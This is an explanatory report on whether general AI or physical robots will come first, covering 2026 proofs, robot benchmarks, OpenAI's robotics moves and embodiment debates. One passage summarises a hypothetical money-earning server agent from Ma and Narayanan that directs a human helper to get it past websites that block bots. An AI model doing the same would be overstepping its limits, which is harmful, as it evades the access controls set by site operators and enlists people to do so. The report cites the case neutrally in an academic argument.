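# Whether general intelligence or robots in the real world should come first in AI development, and what the order means for risk

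## What the question asks and the terms it needs

AI research has long aimed to build machines that can think about almost anything and machines that can do useful physical work. For most of the field's history neither was close, so it mattered little which would come first. The order matters now because the two are progressing at different rates. Researchers and companies disagree about whether robots need broadly intelligent AI before they can work in ordinary factories, homes and care settings, or whether useful robots will be developed separately, perhaps earlier. The answer affects how soon machines will take over physical work, whose jobs will go first, and how long AI systems will depend on human workers.

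Two events in late November 2026 show how much better AI was at mathematics than at controlling a robot. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood for 167 years. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Five days after the announcement, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported a test in which leading language models controlled a simulated humanoid. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they got five dishes into the rack. None of the models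 finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

The same models mostly played a given melody on a toy piano, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got every sum on an abacus right, but they failed with dishes and cloth. These were general models with five practice runs per task, so the result measures how far general intelligence carries over to controlling a body. It doesn't measure how well the best household robots that engineers can build would do.

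### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the work a person can do remotely, such as programming, accounting or running a project by telephone and e-mail. This definition deliberately doesn't require a body. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, proposed a test that does, in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee. Under Wozniak's test, AGI could not come before household robots, because an AGI would have to be a household robot. Defining AGI by remote work leaves the order an open question of fact, though the boundary is slightly unclear, since people also fly drones and operate cranes from a distance.

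Present models fall short of this standard. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of work on an ordinary computer. Superintelligence is a much higher standard than AGI and means an intellect well beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) noted that some people wondered whether the Riemann proof was the beginning of superintelligence, but one theorem is weak evidence of ability across many fields.

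Embodied AI senses and acts through a physical machine, such as a robot arm, a car or a humanoid. Teleoperation means that a person controls a robot remotely, either to get work done or to record movements as training data. Transfer is a robot's ability to do a task with objects, or in places, that its training did not include. A factory robot can get by with little transfer if the parts and lighting stay constant, but a robot that cleans ten homes needs more because the rooms and objects differ.

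Deployment means regular use outside the laboratory for people who depend on the result. A filmed demonstration does not count, because nobody is worse off if the robot fails during filming.

### Necessity, forecast and choice

The question "Does general intelligence have to come before useful robots?" can be about necessity (whether robots could do a given range of work without AGI), forecasting (which will arrive first), or choice (which order would leave people better off, if anyone can influence it).

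An engineer who designs machines for lifting patients out of bed could hold the following three views without contradicting herself. She thinks AGI isn't necessary for her machines, because lifting a patient safely doesn't require the ability to draft contracts or prove theorems. She still expects AGI to come first, because investors put more money into language models than into machines like hers. And she would prefer that robots came first, so that hospitals could get used to one modest machine at a time.

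Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. A single robot of limited intelligence that does the work in question would refute the claim that the work requires AGI. Laboratory failures cannot prove that claim, however many there are, because the next design might succeed. A forecast depends on how fast success rates improve, how quickly companies can collect data and build machines, and what customers will pay. The choice of which should come first depends on values and on whether anyone can influence the order. Only one answer leads directly to another. If some kind of robot work does require AGI, the forecast must put AGI before that work.

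Whether useful robots require AGI depends on the kind of robot. Industrial arms have welded car bodies for decades without anything like general intelligence, so not all useful robots require it. A robot that can clean any kitchen it finds itself in may still require it. A weaker claim, easily confused with the strict one, is that AGI is unnecessary in principle but makes robots so much cheaper to design and program that few people will deploy general-purpose ones without it.

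### Capability, deployment and spread

A robot has a capability if it can do a task under some set of conditions. It is deployed when people rely on it to do that task. Spread is the share of that kind of work that machines do across the economy, and it depends on prices, regulation, repair services and factory output as well as on what the machines can do. Years can pass between a capability and its deployment, and a deployed machine may take decades to spread.

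*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), by a group signing as the Joint Research Team, shows how wide the first of these gaps can be. The group ran OpenAI's general model on twelve robot benchmarks. It let the model study recorded demonstrations beforehand, where a benchmark had them, and on most benchmarks allowed up to ten times the usual number of steps. Under these conditions, the model beat earlier methods by wide margins. But a simulator pauses while the model computes. On one benchmark, RoboDojo, the standard step limits correspond to 8 to 76 seconds of robot motion, while the model spent an average of 55 minutes computing.

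The team then built a simulated flat in which the clock kept running, and gave the model no demonstrations. The model opened a refrigerator to put milk away and left the door open for nearly eight minutes. It also let a sink overflow. When it cooked an egg, it correctly judged that the egg had set, but the burner stayed on for about 90 more seconds and the egg charred. The egg illustrates the distinction, because the model judged correctly but acted too late. The team describes these episodes as few and qualitative, and they took place in a simulated kitchen, not a real one.

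Capability is improving quickly. The robotics company XDOF tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 16 tasks with real two-armed robots and measured a 41.2% success rate, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (*GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型*, 2026). Even at the higher rate, the robots failed more than half the time, so a household could not depend on them.

### Four cases

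A robot vacuum cleaner is embodied AI by any definition. Millions of homes have one, and it has little intelligence. It even transfers well, working in flats its makers never saw, because they chose a task that makes transfer easy. Floors are flat, a low disc fits under the sofa, and a missed patch of dust hardly matters. The vacuum cleaner is a valid counterexample to the claim that robots need general intelligence, but a nearly worthless one, since hardly anyone who makes that claim has vacuuming in mind.

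Driverless taxis are a stronger example of deployment without AGI. Driving is skilled work among unpredictable people, where errors can kill, and the company Waymo carries passengers in more than ten American cities with nobody at the wheel. But this is only one occupation, and human drivers still make nearly all of the world's car journeys. Whether driverless taxis already count towards a world in which robots came first depends on how widespread one requires them to be.

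NEO, a humanoid robot from the Norwegian-American company 1X, raises a different difficulty because a person somewhere else can supply its intelligence. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and 1X planned to bring it to American homes at the end of 2026, at first with operators steering it because it could not work fully on its own, according to Mielnik (2026) in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*. In October the robot was on sale and still worked under an operator in a virtual-reality headset, according to the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра (2026) in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*. Putting a teleoperated NEO in a home therefore deploys a robot body but not yet embodied AI. If an operator can complete a chore through NEO, the body is good enough for that chore and only the autonomous control is missing. Vargas (2026),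 in *Home robots can already walk*, describes the product similarly, as having hands with touch sensing and force control but no reliable autonomy for everyday chores.

Finally, in AI-directed human labour, AI decides what physical work to do and a person does it. For example, a language model could use video from a technician's phone to tell the technician which valve to close. This is not embodied AI, because no robot takes part. It needs no new machinery and could spread about as fast as software does, so an AGI without robots could still act in the physical world through people. Because it would still need those people, it would not be self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machines that could maintain and expand themselves if all human labour stopped.

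### Who expects which order

In the intelligence-first order, broadly capable AI arrives before robots are widespread and then helps to design and run them. OpenAI now follows this order. In an interview for *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026), Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, interprets the company as regarding robotics as "no longer a special problem" and as one more application of a general model.

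In the deployment-first order, robots of limited intelligence become widespread before AGI exists. 1X is an example, more through its actions than its arguments. It sells a robot with limited autonomy now and has operators do what the robot cannot.

Both could also arrive together in a single system. In an interview for *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026), Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, called it "totally possible" for one large model to reason well and also move a robot well, but did not predict whether or when this would happen. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, objected in the same article that Astra is too slow, reacts poorly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on board a robot. Shen said a robot would therefore still need a small local model in case its connection drops.

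### How OpenAI left robotics, returned and reorganised

OpenAI's own history looks like a verdict for the intelligence-first view. It is a murkier one than it looks.

In 2019 OpenAI presented a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. Its researchers had trained the control software in simulation before moving it to a physical hand. According to *Bye Bye Bots*, OpenAI shut the robotics programme in October 2020. Outsiders learned of the closure only in July 2021, when the co-founder Wojciech Zaremba mentioned it on a podcast, Gradient Dissent's *What could make AI conscious?*. His main reason, quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, was that the company made "gigantic progress" wherever it had plenty of data, and robotics had little. *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021) reports that Zaremba also said some components had been missing "from the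 perspective of AGI", though he said he still strongly believed in the team's approach.

Both reasons concern the quickest way to AGI for a company that wanted it, and neither is a claim that robots need AGI. The idea that leaving robotics to work on AGI might eventually help robots came from outside the company. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's pivot from robotics acknowledges the power of simulation* (2021) raised the possibility that a general system familiar with video-game controllers and camera feeds could quickly learn to teleoperate a robot. Something close to this happened soon after GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026. People connected the model to cheap robot arms and found that it could specify the gripper's positions directly, though it paused for seconds between movements, as Williams reported.

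By then OpenAI had long since returned to robotics. It rebuilt a team in 2024 and announced a partnership with Figure, a humanoid maker. The partnership ended in February 2025, when Figure decided to develop its own robot AI. On 19 September 2026 OpenAI's website listed 27 robotics jobs, up from 11 in May, including jobs in actuators (the motors and gears that move a joint), firmware, supply chains and real-world data collection, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI重新组建机器人团队 27个招聘岗位揭示全栈硬件战略* (2026). In October the chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the company was building a humanoid and said the "brain" was harder to make than the body, according to Parvez's *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* (2026).

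In November OpenAI dissolved the stand-alone team. The researchers joined its main research group, and the hardware and applied robotics staff went to the division that builds products. The company told Shao that at the start of the year its researchers had expected to build robot control on Sora, its video-generation model, but had changed their minds because Astra could control robots directly. OpenAI may also have had financial reasons. It reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its latest quarter, and it had already dropped Sora to free computing power.

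The reorganisation is good evidence of what OpenAI expects, so it bears on the forecast. It is weak evidence about necessity, because two months earlier the company was hiring people to design actuators and gather robot data, work that a general model had evidently not made unnecessary. OpenAI has kept its humanoid project, and Altman is aiming for a first public demonstration in 2027.

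## Whether general intelligence needs a body

Some philosophers and AI researchers think AGI depends on robots, because no machine will become generally intelligent until it has a body. If they are right, the intelligence-first order is either impossible or needs robots much earlier than its supporters assume.

The idea dates from the beginning of the field. In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing considered building a thinking machine by replacing a man's parts one by one with cameras, microphones and motors, controlled by a distant computer. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence* that Turing thought this was probably the "sure" route but too slow and impractical. Turing preferred to find out what a brain could do more or less without a body, and suggested trying games, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics.

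### The argument, step by step

According to the argument that AGI needs a body, words mean something to a system only if it can connect them to things it senses and acts on, and it learns what causes what by intervening in the world and seeing what changes. Text allows neither sensing nor intervention, so a system that learns only from text will lack both meaning and causal understanding. On this view, it cannot become general without them.

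In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more characters, so the learner never connects the character for "horse" to actual horses. Harnad's solution is to ground basic words in the senses. A system first forms internal copies of what it sees, which let it tell one horse from another. It then learns which features separate horses from mules and donkeys, and "horse" becomes the name for whatever has those features. Other words can get their meaning from these basic ones, so someone who knows horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a sentence.

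In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the same reasoning to language models. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns the statistical patterns in the islanders' messages well enough to impersonate one of them. When the other islander meets a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is. Philosophers have not settled the matter. *Understanding AI* (2024) argues that language models already understand language in an elementary sense, partly because large amounts of text mirror the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still deeply divided.

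The step about causes rests on the difference between watching and doing. Someone who only watches a barometer fall before storms might think it causes them, but pushing the needle down and getting no storm would show that it doesn't. *Position: A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) argues that language models pick up correlations within sequences but miss the causal relations behind them. It cites a 1963 experiment in which one kitten could move a carousel while a second only rode on it. Both saw the same things, but only the kitten in control developed normal vision. This is weaker evidence for needing a body than it seems, because the passenger also had a body but lacked control over what it saw.

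Brooks turned these ideas into a research programme. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) proposed the "physical grounding hypothesis", which holds that an intelligent system must get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action, so typed input and output do not count. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and the first vertebrates about 550 million years ago, but writing is less than 5,000 years old. Brooks inferred from this that language and reasoning are fairly simple to add once an animal can sense its surroundings and move about in them. He knew that the same dates could also suggest that symbols were the key invention and that AI should start with them, but he rejected that reading because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones.

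Herbert, a robot built by Rodney Brooks's group, wandered around offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks, even though its behaviour modules exchanged no messages with each other. Kirsh replied to Brooks in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991). He granted that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but maintained that there is a limit to what a creature can do without concepts.

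Brooks called his hypothesis an empirical one. In 1991 he added that humans are proof that human organisation is sufficient for intelligence, but that nobody knew whether it was necessary. The same caution applies to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which hypothesises that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, partly because every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body. Those examples are also all made of living cells, yet few engineers conclude that AGI must be made of living cells too.

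The fullest recent defence of the last step, from missing experience to missing generality, is *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, a 2025 essay in The Gradient by Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University. People know that "The fridge is in the apple" is wrong because they know how big fridges are. Spiegel suggests that a language model could instead learn a special grammatical rule that allows apples in fridges but not fridges in apples, and that with enough text it could learn such a rule for every case. It would then talk sensibly about the world without having a model of it. Spiegel also discounts experiments in which researchers recovered the position on an Othello board from the internal states of a model trained only on lists of moves. He points out that Othello is a game of symbols that two people could play with pen and paper, unlike a physical task such as sweeping a floor.

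### Three strengths of the claim

"AGI needs a body" can mean that a body is part of what general intelligence is, that a system needs a body to acquire general intelligence, or only that a body is a useful source of data.

Spiegel holds the first of these views more or less by definition, because he says a true AGI must be able to repair a car, untie a knot and prepare food. Tan and Jaiswal (2023) come close to it in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, writing that AGI without a broad range of physical abilities would be much less useful or meaningful. AGI does need a body under definitions like these, but they leave open whether a system without one could do all remote work, which is what AGI means here. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) gives a more substantial reason. It argues that legal concepts such as assault and trespass presuppose someone with a body that others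 can harm or confine, and that a system that learns concepts from language before it controls a body reverses the human order of development. Human-like intelligence may well need a body for these reasons. But a lawyer who drafts an assault claim from home only has to use the concept correctly, and the paper would need a further argument to show that a bodiless system must get it wrong.

Harnad's dictionary, Brooks's evolutionary history and the kittens all support the view that a system needs a body to acquire general intelligence. If that view is right, AI trained without a body will stop improving somewhere short of AGI. Even then, robots wouldn't have to be widespread before AGI arrived, because a company could train its model on a few hundred robots in a laboratory and then sell only the software.

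Few people dispute that bodies are a useful source of data. Paolo and colleagues point out that a robot with several kinds of sensor records sight, sound and movement together, so nobody has to match up separate datasets afterwards. This matters for how quickly and cheaply AGI can be built, but it is no reason to think AGI needs a body.

Because there is no agreed test for AGI, Tan and Jaiswal also expect most discerning researchers to remain unconvinced that a system has reached it until the system has operated a robot successfully for a long time in uncontrolled surroundings. They may be right about what researchers will say, but a system can have an ability before anyone agrees that it does.

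### The mathematical results of 2026 as evidence

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, posed by Paul Erdős in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers found simpler proofs within days. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that one of its models had found the core of a subexponential-time algorithm for the problem with no human input.

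None of these models had a body. In 2025 Spiegel had written in The Gradient that models become more limited as tasks get further from their training data, and that they copy human concepts when they should be learning to form new ones. But a disproof that mathematicians had failed to find for eighty years was not in any model's training data. The results also create a dilemma for the argument from meaning. Either the models grounded their symbols without a body, or original reasoning doesn't require grounded symbols.

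Harnad's later work leans towards the second possibility. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he denies that ChatGPT understands anything, but admits he is surprised by how much it can do and suggests that its words draw indirectly on the experience of the people who wrote its training text. Part of what he denies is the feeling of meaning something by a sentence, and a machine could do the accounts without that feeling. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) avoids the word "understanding" to stay out of verbal disputes. That seems the right policy here, since AGI in this report is a matter of what work a system can do.

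Still, mathematics is where a body should matter least, because its rules can be written out in full and a program can check each step of a formal proof. Spiegel's contrast places mathematics with pen and paper, so the results don't refute his claim about sweeping floors. They also don't show that text alone is enough. Leading models now also learn from images, and they practise on problems where software can check their answers, which is a limited form of intervention. Text may lack sensing and acting, but leading models are less and less limited to text.

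The proofs don't settle whether a model without a body can predict how physical objects will behave. General models of the same generation mostly failed at loading a dishwasher. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) accept that physical intuition may require a body but argue that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition. That is right for most remote work, but less clearly so for an engineer who reviews a crane lift from photographs and has to foresee how the load will swing. Not all the robot failures came from poor physical understanding, though. Slowness caused the charred egg, for example. The rapid gains on XDOF's real robots also suggest that general models haven't reached a fixed limit.

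The proofs are also weak evidence about whether a system can learn on the job. Paolo and colleagues object that large models are static, because engineers train them on a prepared dataset and the models then stop changing with experience. A human assistant who has worked for a client for six months knows the client's habits and which invoices always arrive late. Remote jobs depend on that kind of learning, so a system without it would fall short of AGI. But a body wouldn't supply it. A robot that runs a fixed model has the same defect, and a program that could update itself could learn how an office works without a body. GPT-6 Astra's weaker results on ordinary computer work are another reason to doubt that a body is what's missing, since that work doesn't need one either.

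### Whether simulation, video and software count

How much the embodiment thesis rules out depends on what counts as a body, and its defenders define the term broadly. Tan and Jaiswal include virtual environments. Paolo and colleagues go further and count anything that perceives its environment, acts on it and learns from it, including a network router that adapts to traffic. They consider social media recommendation systems closer to embodiment than language models are, because those systems learn almost entirely from users' reactions. By this definition, an AI agent that writes code, runs it and learns from the errors has a body, so the thesis may be true without being a reason to build robots before AGI.

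Ma and Narayanan describe much the same agent and call it disembodied. They reserve "embodiment" for presence in physical space, and argue that intelligence needs grounding, a consistent link between symbols and something outside them, together with the chance to act and see the result. Their example is an agent on a server that has to earn a set amount of money by a deadline. It sells code fixes and data processing, works out which jobs pay best and does more of those. It relies on a little labour from a cooperative human, who follows its directions to transfer money and get it past websites that block bots, but contributes no ideas.

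The example is persuasive about remote work. As a general argument, it depends a good deal on Ma and Narayanan's definition of intelligence as motivation, prediction, causal understanding and learning from experience, which makes no reference to the physical world. They acknowledge that other definitions could lead to other conclusions. They also concede that AI will probably arise first through embodiment, because rich and consistent digital environments are hard to build. Given the results of 2026, they seem to have overestimated that likelihood.

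The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had made a similar case in 1993 in *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks. He proposed studying intelligent agents in operating systems and databases. These environments are real because an agent's commands have actual effects, and experiments in them are cheap and avoid many side issues of hardware. Progress so far supports Etzioni's case, since the systems that now do research-level work mostly read and write symbols, the kind of input and output that Brooks had dismissed.

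Learning from video or in simulation falls between learning from text and learning with a physical body. A system that watches video sees real objects fall and liquids spill but cannot change what happens, like the kitten that only rode the carousel. A physics simulator lets a system act, but only in a programmed approximation of the world. Neither is embodied AI in the sense used here, because neither involves a physical machine.

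### World models

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, agrees with the embodiment camp that text is not enough, but his remedy is a world model, which predicts how a situation will change if the system takes a particular action. The system can then compare the likely results of several actions before performing any. LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposed that machines should learn most of this model by observation, as infants do before they can do much with their hands. He has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. His designs predict a compressed description of a video instead of every pixel, leaving out details that nobody can foresee, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. Tan and Jaiswal noted that this work hardly mentions embodiment.

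Meta tested the idea in 2025 with a model called V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. It could then control arms in laboratories it had not seen, and it picked up and moved unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. Nearly all the training was observation, and a small amount of data about action was enough to make the model usable on a robot for simple tasks. This fits the view that bodies are a useful source of data better than the view that intelligence has to develop in a body.

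LeCun then left Meta and founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to develop world models. He has long called language models a dead end on the way to human-level AI. That view is harder to defend for reasoning now that such models settle famous conjectures, but there is less evidence against it for physical work. OpenAI's switch from Sora to Astra for robot control is some evidence against world models, because a video generator has to predict how a scene will unfold. But it was one company's decision, perhaps made partly for financial reasons. It also doesn't show whether Astra has learned its own world model or relies on the rules of thumb that Spiegel describes.

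## Why reasoning was automated before handling objects

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but very hard, and perhaps impossible, to make them see and move about as well as a one-year-old. This observation, which became known as Moravec's paradox, is a reason to expect general intelligence to come before capable robots, but only if the cause of the gap in the 1980s still applies.

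*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how researchers discovered that computers were better at reasoning than at handling objects. By 1965, programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry and solve calculus problems about as well and as fast as college freshmen. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. The best control programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely.

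Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Survival had depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain had become efficient at both. Abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people weren't very good at it. He estimated that computers of the time were a million times more powerful than people at arithmetic, about equal at chess and theorem-proving, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving.

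Moravec himself expected household robots to come before machines that reason like people. He predicted robots that could clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals between about 2000 and 2010, and robots with human-like reasoning between 2030 and 2040. He thought household robots mainly lacked cheap computing power. That power is now available, but the robots he predicted have not followed. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the largest models for manipulation (handling objects) were typically trained with about 1% of the computing power used for leading models in other fields. Developers could have used far more, so something other than computing power was holding them back.

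### Erdil's evolutionary argument

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to repair the explanation that skills are hard to copy because they are old. Age alone can't be the reason, because basic communication is also very old and computers exchange information much faster than people do. Erdil proposed that a hard-to-copy skill must be old, so that natural selection had time to improve it, and that being better at it must have helped animals survive and reproduce. Sight and movement meet both conditions. General reasoning is too recent, and communication was under little pressure from natural selection, since a gifted communicator gains little among animals that communicate badly.

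Moravec wrote of a billion years of experience encoded in the brain's sensory and motor regions, as if babies inherited knowledge. By Erdil's arithmetic, the genome is too small to hold much such knowledge. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so recording their strengths at one byte each would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes. (Erdil gives 400, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) The brain therefore holds over 100,000 times as much information as the genome. Genes can specify the brain's layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts, but a person has to learn the rest. In machine-learning terms, evolution selected the network's design and training method, and the network is trained during each person's lifetime.

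At 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second, a brain performs 10^23 to 10^25 operations in its first 30 years, which is about a billion seconds. Training a leading AI model takes at least as many operations and uses much more data than a person could take in. If these models' learning methods were as good as the brain's, they would already be superhuman. Erdil infers that the brain has better methods for some skills, and that these are the skills evolution selected for longest and most strongly. He acknowledges that this assumes a better design existed for evolution to find.

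Erdil predicted from this that AI would early on take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, writing, composing, digital art, and much of what senior managers do remotely. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later. He did not include teachers and pharmacists in this later group, although they also work in person, because their jobs need little dexterity.

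The mathematical results of 2026 are consistent with reasoning being automated before handling objects, but they don't show how much longer it will take to automate plumbing than mathematics. Erdil has been cautious about timing. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he put his median for the full automation of remote work at about 20 years away.

Erdil also offers a rule of thumb that the more the best people outperform the median person after equal training, the less natural selection has worked on a skill, and the sooner AI will master it. One reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that hardly anyone could become an Olympic gymnast, however long they trained. Another replied that gymnastics, unlike walking, isn't an ancient skill, and that an ordinary 30-year-old could walk a marathon in about 4.5 times the record time. But if gymnastics is too recent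 to count, so are plumbing and surgery, which Erdil expects to resist automation.

### Narayanan's objections

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, rejects the paradox altogether in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology. He points out that nobody has tested it. Testing it would mean rating how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plotting one rating against the other.

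He thinks believers in Moravec's paradox go wrong in their choice of sample. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as judging the brightness of an image or playing tic-tac-toe. Others are too hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts. AI researchers find neither kind interesting. They work on tasks that people do easily and AI can't yet do, like playing soccer, and on tasks that are hard for people and easy for computers, like searching the web. Anyone who looks only at those tasks will see a strong negative relationship between difficulty for people and difficulty for computers. An earlier blog post, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, made much the same point and concluded that the two kinds of difficulty are largely unrelated.

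This refutes the popular version of the paradox, in which whatever people find hard is easy for AI. It is a weaker objection to Moravec's own claim, which compares two particular kinds of task, and to Erdil, who says only that human and machine difficulty are weakly correlated at best. Selective attention may explain why people talk about soccer and not tic-tac-toe, but it can't explain why soccer is still hard for robots. The early laboratories did not ignore robots either, since MIT and Stanford were working on robot arms in the early 1970s. Later neglect may have widened the gap. A magazine article quoted in *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* reported that robotics had fewer people and less money than AI, and that investors expected poor returns because of the field's record. The neglect was therefore partly a result of the difficulty.

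Narayanan finds the evolutionary story dubious too. Moravec was thinking of programs like STRIPS, a planner from the 1970s that worked out how to stack blocks. Such programs did well in closed domains with complete rules but failed elsewhere because they lacked common sense, which is itself supposed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Narayanan speculates that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine can learn without the older abilities it depends on. He is right that Moravec mistook success on narrow formal problems for success at reasoning in general. But he wrote before the mathematical results of 2026. Superhuman reasoning, which he called a myth, now exists in at least some of mathematics.

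Narayanan's argument is strongest on robots. He rejects as false comfort the common claim, based on Moravec's paradox, that robotics is too hard for a sudden breakthrough or sudden job losses. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning sharply improved object recognition around 2012. The main scientific ideas behind that improvement dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared.

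Something similar may be happening with robot hands. The roboticist Benjie Holson devised a set of household challenges for humanoids, and Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reported that robots beat it within months. Holson had thought that using a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but the company Physical Intelligence managed both with cameras alone, by training on more demonstrations. But *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that the company's robots succeeded at the challenges only about 52% of the time on average. Holson has since published a harder list, described in the newsletter Understanding AI, which includes making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg. Even the two tasks he calls "long horizon" take no more than five minutes.

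Narayanan advises against trying to predict breakthroughs, because new technology spreads slowly enough to leave time to react. Waymo, for example, began testing cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. This may be good advice about how technology spreads, but it doesn't help explain why one capability came before another.

### Recorded text and automatic checks

Narayanan suggests in passing that AI reasoning may be limited by a lack of verifiers, which are ways to check quickly and accurately whether an answer is good. A chess program can learn from the results of millions of games, but nobody can score millions of legal arguments. Together with the supply of data, this could explain the gap without reference to evolution.

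People had written down an enormous amount before anyone thought of training a model on it. *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. Robots need video paired with the motor commands that produced each movement, and hardly anyone had saved such records. In August 2025, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley, estimated that the largest dataset recorded by teleoperation held about one year of data. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, had 22 years of data from sorting packages, but the task and surroundings hardly varied. Other firms now record robot data purely for training. IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* reports that Scale AI gathered more than 100,000 hours in under a year, which is over 11 years of continuous recording.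 Goldberg's estimate for text and images is still nearly 9,000 times as large.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that AI is easier to train on a task if people agree on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked. Formal proofs meet nearly all of these conditions, because software can check thousands of attempts in parallel. Wiping kitchen counters with a robot meets them poorly, because each attempt takes minutes on a real machine, somebody has to make the counter dirty again, and a camera may miss a film of grease.

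Wei supports his "law" by noting that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. But he also says a benchmark must be easy to check to become popular, so his evidence has the same selection problem that Narayanan found in Moravec's paradox. The argument about speed doesn't depend on benchmarks, though. A system that gets a thousand corrections in the time another gets one will usually learn faster.

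Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) also attribute AI's uneven abilities to a missing training signal in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, specifically for brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it. Their examples include lifelong learning and social reasoning, so not all of AI's weaknesses are physical.

### Why crossing a room was easier than picking up a glass

The evolutionary account and the account from training conditions imply different orders for automating physical skills, which allows a rough test. Animals of every kind have been finding their way around for hundreds of millions of years, while finely controlled hands are much more recent and found mostly in primates. If long selection makes a skill hard to copy, navigation should have taken longer to automate than manipulation, but it matured first. Rivière and Denain found in February 2026 that robots were already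 delivering food and inspecting underwater pipes, while most handling of objects remained in the laboratory.

Rivière and Denain say this is because navigation tolerates larger errors. A robot crossing a room can notice and correct a 10 cm error, but a robot hand that is 10 cm off will miss a glass or knock it over, and may not get a second try. Even a hand in the right place has to control the forces of contact. Goldberg says an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

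Contact is also hard to predict. In an interview, *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn’t here yet*, Goldberg describes pushing a pencil across a table with one finger. The pencil soon swings away, and its path depends on microscopic details of the surfaces underneath, which no camera can see. He thinks no model will ever predict that path exactly. People avoid the problem by closing their fingers around the pencil so that it can't swing away.

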